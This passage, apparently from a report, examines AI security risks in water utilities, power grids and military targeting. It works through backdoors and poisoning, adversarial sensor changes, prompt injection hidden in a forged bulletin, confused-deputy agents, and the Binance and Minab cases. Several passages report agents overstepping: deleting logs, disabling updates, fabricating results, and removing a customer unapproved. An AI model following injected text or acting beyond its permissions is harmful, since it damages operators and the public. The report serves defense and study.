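The two follow-ups found opposite trends with model size. In the file-path experiment, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent at 600 million parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After further training, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The two experiments tested different behaviors and measured them differently, and all of these models are far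 smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear which trend would hold for the leading models.

### Bought models, libraries and updates

Most utilities will buy a model or adapt one from a public website instead of training their own. The model also depends on software libraries and on updates from its supplier. An attacker who gets into any part of this supply chain can reach the plant without breaking into it directly.

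A model file can carry ordinary malware because some common file formats allow code to run when the file is opened. Smith and Ingram report that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 100 malicious models in early 2024, and that such files were still turning up a year later. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The standard installation program installed the false package instead of the real one, and the false package collected user names, system settings and files from victims' computers.

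A file without malware can still contain a poisoned model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have built backdoors that persist after a buyer fine-tunes the model. Other backdoors appear only after a developer compresses the model, storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device. An operator who tests only the full model can therefore find nothing wrong and then install a compressed copy that misbehaves on a controller.

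Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures, turning on a library's safe-loading options and testing new models on isolated machines. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the supplier signed, which protects against a swap on the way to the plant but not against training data that was poisoned before the signing. Investigators can sometimes trace a bad answer to poisoned records, but they need the training data, which the supplier may not share.

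### Small changes to many readings

A model can fail on an adversarial input, one altered to mislead it, even if its training data is clean and its file is untouched. A linear classifier shows how this works. It multiplies each value in the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and bases its decision on the total.

Suppose the utility uses such a classifier to decide whether the old district needs more pressure. The classifier takes 100 pressure readings from across the network and gives half of them a weight of +0.4 and the other half a weight of −0.4. If the weighted total is above 0, the output is "pump harder". On this night the total is −1.0, so the correct answer is to leave the pumps alone.

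The attacker raises every reading with a positive weight by 0.05 bar and lowers every reading with a negative weight by the same amount. In a main at 5 bar, this is a change of 1 percent. Each change adds only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the total, but 100 of them add 2.0. The total rises from −1.0 to +1.0, and the classifier recommends pumping harder.

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If each reading were off by 0.05 bar, up or down at random, the total would typically move by about 0.2, and the chance of it reaching 0 would be less than one in a million. If every sensor read 0.05 bar too high, the positive and negative weights would cancel exactly. The attack works because it changes each reading in the direction that moves the total toward 0, but an engineer can see that pattern only by comparing the readings with the true pressures.

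The more inputs a model has, the smaller the change to each one can be. With 10,000 readings and the same weights, changing each reading by 0.0005 bar would be enough. Even a small photograph contains tens of thousands of pixel values, which helps explain why people often cannot see what an attacker has changed. One explanation for why small changes also work on neural networks, which are not linear overall, is that the networks behave almost linearly when the inputs change only slightly. Halder and colleagues list several other explanations, including the shape of the boundaries between a model's categories and its use of patterns that predict well but are not robust.

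Knowing the model's weights makes the attack easier but is not essential. An attacker who doesn't know them can submit inputs and observe the outputs, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Defenders can train a model on correctly labeled adversarial inputs, combine its answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input, or prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter the result. Vassilev and colleagues regard these as the most promising defenses, but the first two reduce accuracy and the third does not yet work for very large models.

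### Physical objects and real sensors

An attacker who controls an image file can set every pixel, but one who alters an object in front of a camera has to allow for changing distance, angle and light, and for the limits of the camera. Researchers have still used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and black and white stickers to fool road sign classifiers. People can see these alterations but have little reason to find them suspicious.

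To change 100 pressure readings in a water network in a chosen pattern, an attacker has to control 100 sensors or the system that collects their data. The false values also have to be consistent with each other, because the pressures at the two ends of a pipe are related to the flow through it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in network security, where techniques developed for images often produce data that could not occur in practice.

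Smith and Ingram argue that once attackers are inside a system, ordinary cyberattacks on its AI components are often more practical than mathematical attacks. An attacker with that access might get the model to recommend 11 bar by sending it a single, grossly false low reading, which a broken sensor could also send.

### One model at many sites

A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of several systems because they share a component or a weakness. Suppose 40 utilities buy the same AI model to recommend pump settings, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting a dangerous recommendation on a given night. If the causes are independent, two particular utilities will both get one on about 1 night in 10,000. If the same cold weather triggers a flaw in the shared model everywhere, all 40 can get one on 1 night in 100. A second copy of the model, installed as a check on the first, would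 give the same wrong answer.

If 40 utilities use the same supplier's model, one successful intrusion at the supplier can affect all of them. A faulty update also reaches every customer, so the same problem can occur without an attack. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk but may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same small alteration misled image models of different designs.

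*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a workshop of security and AI experts, notes that when many devices run locally adapted versions of one central model, an attack that works on one version may not work well on another. This can limit the damage, but a fix that works at one plant may also fail at the next. Removing a weakness from a model may require retraining, which can be expensive and can make the model less accurate in normal use.

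### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of these attacks have only worked in laboratories, as Musser and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. The documented exceptions come mainly from online services. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition that US state agencies used for unemployment claims. People wore masks or showed deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it, and the company shut it down within a day. Attackers also sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples to VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files, so that it would misclassify a type of ransomware.

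The malicious files on Hugging Face and the fake PyTorch package were real attacks too, but they spread ordinary malware and did not exploit the way models learn. None of the real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues or Smith and Ingram describe involves a power grid, a water plant, a transport network or a weapon. The 2026 poisoning studies are experiments on models the researchers trained themselves. There is very little public evidence of such attacks on infrastructure.

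The objection is therefore a fair description of what has happened so far, but a less reliable guide to the risk, because a model with a backdoor looks like a working model and the victim may never discover the backdoor.

In the real cases, attackers seem to prefer simple methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating which alteration would best fool the detector. In the poisoning cases, Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal's classifier all kept learning from material that outsiders could send them. The fictional pump model is harder to poison because it learns only from the utility's own readings, and only every few months. If the supplier added data from customers' smart meters, anyone who could tamper with a meter could influence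 what the model learns.

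## AI assistants and agents that read documents and operate other systems

An attacker who wants to poison the pump model needs access to its training records and may have to wait months for the next update. Attacking a language model is quicker, because it receives instructions in the same form as everything else it reads. Suppose the fictional utility adds an assistant built on a large language model. It reads emails, maintenance tickets and suppliers' bulletins, answers operators' questions, and can open work orders and change alarm limits through the utility's other software. Anyone who can get the assistant to read a document may be able to influence what it does.

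### Instructions and data in one stream

The software around a language model combines the developer's standing instructions, the operator's question, any documents the assistant has looked up, and the results from other tools into one long sequence of text. The model generates its reply from the whole sequence, so it does not keep program and data apart as the utility's pump controllers do.

Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins and train the model to give its standing instructions priority over text in a document. But the model learns this priority from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it, so an attacker can look for wording the examples did not cover.

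A model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. An operator who asks the assistant to plan a pump restart according to the manual wants it to follow the manual. A sentence about which valve to close first is useful in that manual but dangerous in a forged bulletin. Whether the model should follow the sentence depends on who wrote it and what the operator wanted, and the model may not be able to tell either from the wording alone.

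Databases once had a similar weakness: attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to receive instructions separately from the text they read.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or any access to the model or its training data. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026, gives the example of a phishing email that makes an email-monitoring agent download malware. Web searches also create an opening for prompt injection because they add text from strangers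 to the model's input. At the utility, an attacker could forge a supplier's bulletin and include a line, in type too pale for a person to notice, asking the assistant to raise an alarm limit.

### What a success rate measures

Testers can measure how well an agent resists prompt injection by giving it ordinary tasks in an isolated copy of its working environment. They plant instructions in some of the material it reads and count how often the agent follows them. They also need to run the tasks without the planted instructions for comparison.

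The resulting rate is only one part of the risk:

chance of harm per attempt = chance the text reaches the agent × chance the agent obeys × chance the action goes through

Suppose half of an attacker's emails reach the assistant, it obeys 2 percent of those it reads, and nothing checks its actions. Each email then has a 1 percent chance of doing harm. An attacker can easily send many emails, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 87 percent. If an operator has to approve each change and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones, that chance falls to 18 percent. If the assistant has no permission to change alarm limits, no email can make it change them.

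A rate from one test may not apply to another plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that many existing security tests for agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Tests that use a fixed set of planted texts are also limited because real attackers can change their wording after each failure. A utility would learn more from testing the assistant with its own documents, tools and permissions than from a supplier's overall score.

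### The confused deputy problem

An outsider without an account at the utility cannot change an alarm limit directly, but the assistant can do it for them if it follows instructions in the outsider's text. The software that stores the limits then receives a valid request from a valid account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority on their behalf.

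The term "confused deputy" dates from the 1980s and comes from a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Programmers can fix such a compiler by making it check whether the user may write to the file. This check is harder for a language model, which may not be able to tell whose request it is carrying out.

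The May 2026 guidance describes an agent that manages purchases. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because they record the actions under the agent's trusted identity, which delays detection.

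In another of the agencies' examples, an insider attacks without hidden text, by asking an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete logs, but the agent is, and it carries out both requests. The deleted records might have shown what else the insider had done.

The utility's attack surface table calculates each weight by dividing damage by effort. Changing an alarm limit might rate 3 for damage. If an attacker has to break into the AI's account to do it, the effort is 4 and the weight is 0.75. If an email from anyone on the internet is enough, the effort falls to 1 and the weight rises to 3.00, more than the 2.50 for the vendor's remote access. This assumes the email usually works. If the model resists most attempts, an effort of 2 and a weight of 1.50 would be fairer.

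The usual precaution is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, and to check them at each request instead of once at start-up. The utility could split the assistant into two agents, one that reads outside email but can't change anything, and another that can change alarm limits but never reads outside email. This only works if the first agent cannot pass free text to the second, because that text could contain the attacker's instruction.

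### The electricity-grid assistant

A corrupted document can do harm even if it contains no instructions. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a company that runs a high-voltage grid and buys an AI assistant from a vendor. The assistant helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. It draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendors' advisories and internal procedures.

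While the grid is under stress, an adversary corrupts one of these sources, a model update or a channel that supplies documents. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe diagnostic step or switching action (opening or closing breakers to reroute power). The operator is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, and may accept the recommendation because it appears consistent with procedure.

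The scenario is illustrative, and the paper does not specify the error. Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts and is supplied by four identical lines, each able to carry 400. One line is out for repair, so the other three carry 300 megawatts each. The adversary alters a note to list the line under repair as back in service. An operator asks whether a second line can come out for an urgent inspection. Relying on the note, the assistant calculates that three lines would remain, carrying 300 megawatts each, and recommends going ahead. Only two would actually remain, carrying 450 megawatts each. If protective equipment then disconnects one of them, the last line must carry all 900.

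The control room display would normally show that the first line is still out, so an operator who looked there would catch the mistake. The attack works only if the operator skips that check, which is more likely when the assistant has usually been right and cites an official-looking note.

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still give this bad advice, because the altered note contains a false claim and no instructions. To catch the error, the company would need to verify where the note came from and compare it with live readings. Thapa and colleagues recommend checking the origin of such material, but point out that these checks cannot prove a system will behave safely. An employee can make the same error by mistake in a note whose origin is fully recorded.

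The paper uses the scenario to illustrate five dimensions of risk. Capability emergence covers the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, such as help with making a convincing forgery. Infiltration pathways are the routes by which corruption gets in, in this case the altered source. Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure to other systems. Control authority concerns who actually decides the outcome, since an operator with formal authority to make the final decision may not have time to make it. Response capacity is the organization's ability to detect, contain and recover from the failure, and it suffers if the grid company and its vendor disagree about who is responsible.

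Thapa and colleagues argue that the usual labels, such as prompt injection or data poisoning, describe parts of such an event without explaining how it grows into a failure of the whole system. The five dimensions explain this better, but they are a way to organize the possibilities, not to estimate how likely each one is. The evidence behind them is also uneven. The researchers found 157 sources relevant to capability emergence but only 23 on cross-system propagation, for which they call the evidence sparse.

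### How errors spread between connected tools

In the grid scenario, other tools may reuse the same incorrect information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. A planning tool that reads the altered note would produce the same result as the assistant, that the second line can be taken out of service. An operator might take this as independent confirmation, but both tools depend on the same note, so it is a common-mode failure.

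When an agent writes documents as well as reading them, an error can remain after its source is corrected. If the assistant files an incident summary stating that the repaired line is in service, it will search that summary along with the other tickets the next day. Correcting the original note leaves the error in the summary and in any maintenance plan that another tool has since based on it. The company would have to find everything that people or tools derived from the note, which is possible only if its tools recorded what they read.

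Such a chain can also begin without an attacker. In an example from the May 2026 guidance, a small flaw in how several agents divide their work causes them to keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of computing resources. Parts of the system fail, and some agents make up results that later agents accept as true. In this state, an agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system, so that a malfunction and an attack become parts of the same incident.

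The example is hypothetical too. Thapa and colleagues consider it plausible that links between AI systems will make failures spread faster than operators can respond, whereas failures of physical equipment have often taken hours to spread. The actual speed would depend on the plant, because a wrong note that a person has to handle at every step spreads no faster than that person works.

### The May 2026 guidance

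Six cybersecurity agencies, including CISA and the NSA from the United States, wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies are from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance sorts the risks of agentic AI into five categories. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

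| Category | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker uses a purchasing agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The owner sets up the agent insecurely | A customer support agent keeps relying on permissions that it should check at every request |
| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent that has to maximize uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
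| Structural | A fault spreads through the links between agents and tools | Agents accept each other's made-up results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused the outcome | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide the source of an error |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models inside them. They recommend setting a clear order of priority among instructions, filtering out malicious ones, and considering how trustworthy each data source is. They expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" many common risks, so most of their other advice aims to limit the damage when those controls fail. They advise owners to restrict an agent's permissions and require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Owners should decide in advance which actions those are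 rather than leave the decision to the agent.

The agencies give stricter advice on where to use agents. They say organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

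Agents are already used in ways that go beyond this. According to the guidance itself, they increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". In a follow-up on July 24, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless encouraged organizations to keep exploring and adopting AI to improve their cybersecurity.

It can also be hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. An assistant that summarizes suppliers' bulletins seems harmless, but the risk changes if the utility later lets it open work orders, or if another agent starts to act on its summaries. A similar gradual change occurs in the agencies' purchasing example, where other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without anyone reviewing its permissions again. A utility would therefore have to reassess the task whenever it connects the agent to something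 new.

Even a trivial task can go wrong without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an August incident in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) cited the case as an example of an agent achieving its goal in a way the user did not intend. If an outsider had planted an instruction to remove the customer, the booking system might have recorded the same change.

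### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that used one of the company's own AI tools. The exchange had an arrangement similar to a power grid's, with an internal AI tool on the same network as systems that could do great damage.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's report. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer about a fake job. After several interviews, they had the engineer download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used this engineer's computer and the company's internal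 AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals.

The sequence of events supports the claim that the AI tool helped the attackers reach two more computers, and that they carried out the rest of the attack with stolen credentials and a script. Constantin opens with the broader claim that they used the tool to take control of the wallets. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a service authorized to sign them. This resembles the confused deputy problem, although the software involved no AI.

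People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded by saying that AI is making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Others took the theft as a sign of future attacks. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to intensify such attacks soon, and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quotes a similar forecast.

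Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, holds nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new element was that the victim had AI. In his view, the poisoned software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission were all familiar methods, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in how people understand a theft that began with fake interviews.

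The known facts fit Segal's account better. Zhao was talking about hacking in general and did not identify a step in this theft that required AI. According to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic traced the money through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents had made decisions. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes thousands of seemingly automated transfers after the theft, but an ordinary script can make those. The attackers may still have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as writing the fake recruiter's messages.

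The attackers may have planted text for Binance's tool to read, which would be prompt injection, or typed requests into it from the engineer's computer. If the tool had only the engineer's access, it probably just saved the attackers time. If it could reach systems the engineer couldn't, it was a confused deputy, and without it the attackers would have needed another way to get to the two wallet developers.

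## What is different in military systems

Armed forces face the same attacks on training data, model files and sensors as a water utility, and the same ordinary breakdowns, but five things make their position harder. An opponent controls much of what their sensors detect, and wartime conditions differ from those in the training data. Most outsiders can't inspect the systems because they are secret, while allies share models and data. People also have to make potentially lethal decisions quickly.

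Suppose an army uses a target recognition model to search drone images for missile launchers, which look much like cargo trucks from above. Analysts check the vehicles the model flags and report confirmed launchers to a commander.

### Opponents and the data of war

The fictional utility's pressure sensors are inside its own pipes, but the army's cameras record things that belong to its opponent, who can paint, cover, move or fake them. A plywood launcher can attract a missile, and a tarpaulin can make a real launcher look like a truck. Jamming, which drowns a signal in radio noise, can blind a radar or cut a drone off from its crew. None of this requires access to the army's computers. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, treats camouflage, concealment and deception as attacks that remain possible even when cyber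 defenses hold.

Machine vision systems can be fooled by things that also fool people, but they can also make mistakes that a person would not expect. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) imagine a tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading the crews to shoot at their own side two miles away. They based this scenario on a real event in which the tanks had no such system. In one experiment they cite, rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system label it a mousetrap.

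Deception can start years before a war. If the opponent parks dummy launchers where satellites will photograph them, and the army's analysts label the pictures "launcher", the model learns to identify dummies as launchers. The opponent has then poisoned the training data without breaking into any system. Retraining during the war creates another opportunity for deception, because the newest images show the current battlefield but also contain whatever the opponent has arranged there. The National Academies committee calls this an inherent trade-off.

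War also produces poor training data, even without deception. The utility's pump model gets a new record every fifteen minutes, and later readings show whether its forecasts were right. An army may go years without seeing an opponent's launchers in use, and may never learn whether a vehicle it destroyed was a launcher. Developers therefore rely on old combat records, selected data and simulations. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) gives the example of a coalition partner's Soviet-era T-72 tank, which a model trained on enemy T-72s labels hostile with 89 percent confidence. That score measures how well the tank matches the training data. If partners operate 60 of the 100 T-72s in an area, a model that labels every T-72 hostile will be wrong about 60 percent of them, however high its confidence scores are.

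Smaller changes can also make a model less accurate. The National Academies committee warns that a model trained without pictures from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold, and that dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can gradually reduce accuracy. Models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike anything in their training data. If the army's model starts to miss launchers after the front moves, the cause could be the new terrain or better camouflage.

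### Secrecy, allies and speed

Outside researchers have found many weaknesses in commercial AI by experimenting with it. Very few people can experiment with a military targeting model. Armed forces have good reason to restrict access, because an opponent who sees the training and test data, even without altering any of it, can work out what will make the system fail. The National Academies committee also found that published attacks usually assume unimpeded access to the model, which an opponent is unlikely to get with a well-defended Air Force system. Secrecy therefore gives the model some protection, though less against attacks developed on a similar, more accessible model. It also excludes people who might have found a flaw before the opponent did.

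Sharing sensor data among allies complicates this further. Britain is expanding Project Nexus, a £19.7 million cloud system that combines sensor data from NATO partners into one picture of the air. If one country's model wrongly labels a convoy hostile and its partners receive the label without the image, a partner running the same model may repeat the error. This would be a common-mode failure, like that of the 40 utilities with one supplier. The partners may also be unable to compare training data, because each keeps its own secret.

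Time is the other constraint. The operator at the utility could reject the 11-bar recommendation and leave the pumps as they were while engineers investigated. A crew that believes a missile is coming has no such safe choice, because waiting can be as deadly as firing. Even planned strikes can leave little time for checks. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says the time operators have to review the intelligence behind a target is "exceedingly small".

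### Why tests miss hidden triggers

Before an air force accepts a weapon, testers measure its performance under set conditions. This works reasonably well for finding faults that lower accuracy in general, since a model that misses a third of all launchers will also miss about a third of those in the test images. A backdoor lowers accuracy only when its trigger is present, and the National Academies committee calls testing for every possible trigger intractable.

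Testing every possible trigger is impractical. Suppose testers know that the trigger is a square of 4 by 4 pixels, each black or white, somewhere in an image of 640 by 480 pixels. There are 65,536 such patterns and 303,849 places to put each one, or about 20 billion combinations. At 1,000 images per second, trying them all on a single photograph takes 230 days. If the square measures 5 by 5 pixels, it takes about 320 years. Real testers don't know the trigger's size or color, or whether it is a patch at all, and attackers can make triggers hard for people and machines to notice.

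Red teams, groups that play the attacker, can narrow the search for attacks by considering what an opponent could place on a battlefield. The Air Force can then train its models to resist the attacks they find. But the committee found that defenses prepared against known attacks are not effective against new ones. Its main defense against backdoors is ordinary computer security that keeps attackers away from the training data. This helps less if the opponent staged the scenes in the training photographs.

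### What run-time checks add

A run-time monitor compares an AI system's output, while the system is in use, with limits that engineers set in advance. If the output goes outside those limits, the monitor can raise an alarm or take control. This can work even if nobody knows what triggers a backdoor, because the monitor reacts to the output. Testers can check the monitor by planting a backdoor of their own, triggering it and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm or takes control.

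The fictional utility has a simple monitor of this kind if its controllers reject any setpoint above 7 bar. A target recognition model is harder to check, because "launcher" and "truck" are both permissible answers. A monitor could instead track how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the army's model normally finds about 20 launchers a day, give or take four or five. A trigger that hides 15 of them cuts the count to 5 and sets off an alarm, but a trigger that hides a single, very important launcher leaves the count at 19, which is within the normal range. The committee therefore recommends monitors for backdoors meant to degrade overall performance.

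The cause of an alarm is also uncertain, because the count would fall to 5 even if the opponent had just driven 15 launchers away. The committee's term "AI corruption" covers both deliberate and unintentional interference, from a break-in at a server to heavy rain on a sensor. Such a broad term suits a monitor, which has to react before anyone knows what happened, but investigators still have to determine afterwards whether the interference was deliberate.

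### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

On March 23, 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, a US Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Nobody had interfered with the battery. Its software classified radar tracks by rules that engineers had written, not rules learned from data. Small Wars Journal sums up the British board of inquiry's findings as faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment. The board's report, which the Ministry of Defence released in 2004, describes how these faults combined.

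The identification logic misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. A friendly aircraft is supposed to answer an electronic query with a coded reply, which should have corrected the error, but the battery received none. The board thought the Tornado's transmitter had probably broken down without its crew noticing. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

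That left the procedures. The Patriot crew had trained more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defense. They followed their training and trusted the system's classification, which was wrong. According to the board, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Small Wars Journal overstates the contrast between this failure of "a single battery's identification system" and an error in today's AI, which would appear in every unit that runs the model. Patriot batteries shared software in 2003 too, and ten days later another one shot down a US Navy fighter after a different misclassification. Learned models make a bigger difference to how failures are investigated. The British board could read the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and judge them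 too broad. With a neural network, it would have had to infer the rule by testing the model on many similar tracks.

### The Minab school strike of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children; other counts are higher. US officials have told reporters that the United States carried out the strike. Its forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan attacks. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list in advance.

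None of the published accounts suggests that anyone tampered with Maven or its data, but they differ on which failures led to the strike and how much AI contributed.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the Minab school strike. The school had once been part of a neighboring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, three years later, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry, so the note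 never reached the commanders. According to a letter to the defense secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office, officials kept revalidating the school as a military target.

Commanders may also have had a chance to catch the mistake. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, cites a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed to be checked again. The targets went onto the strike list anyway. If this is right, the school, which looked like a target because of the old record, remained one because of the decision to go ahead despite the warnings.

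The evidence on AI is less consistent. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, but that holds only if someone had used it to compare old and new images or search public records. A program that relied on the same target database would have repeated the error.

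Later accounts give AI a larger role. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. The headline overstates the article, which presents the AI system as only one of several causes. A French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, credits these findings to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Even that would not settle whether the AI was at fault, because software that draws on a target database can recommend a site that people put there years earlier.

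Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but its claim is compatible with most of the reported facts. Software that works as designed can still lead people to check less carefully.

The role of Claude, which ran inside Maven at the time, is also disputed. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials cited by The New York Times said that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. According to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked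 to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Amodei also told Bloomberg that even such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human kept the final decision. His comment to Bloomberg concerns company policy and does not help establish the cause. But his not knowing Claude's role shows that secrecy extends even to the company that made the model.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision. But a reviewer with an outdated record and little time may approve a target for the same reason the software recommended it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up such errors.

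In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites two older US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed 10 civilians in 2021. These strikes are good evidence that the military makes such mistakes without Maven. Outsiders can't tell whether Maven made the strike on the school more likely, because the Pentagon has not published details such as how the school got onto the final list, what the reviewers saw and how long they had.

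The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside US Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a formal demand for the findings. They were still unpublished on November 26, nine months after the strike.

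### US work on testing and securing military AI

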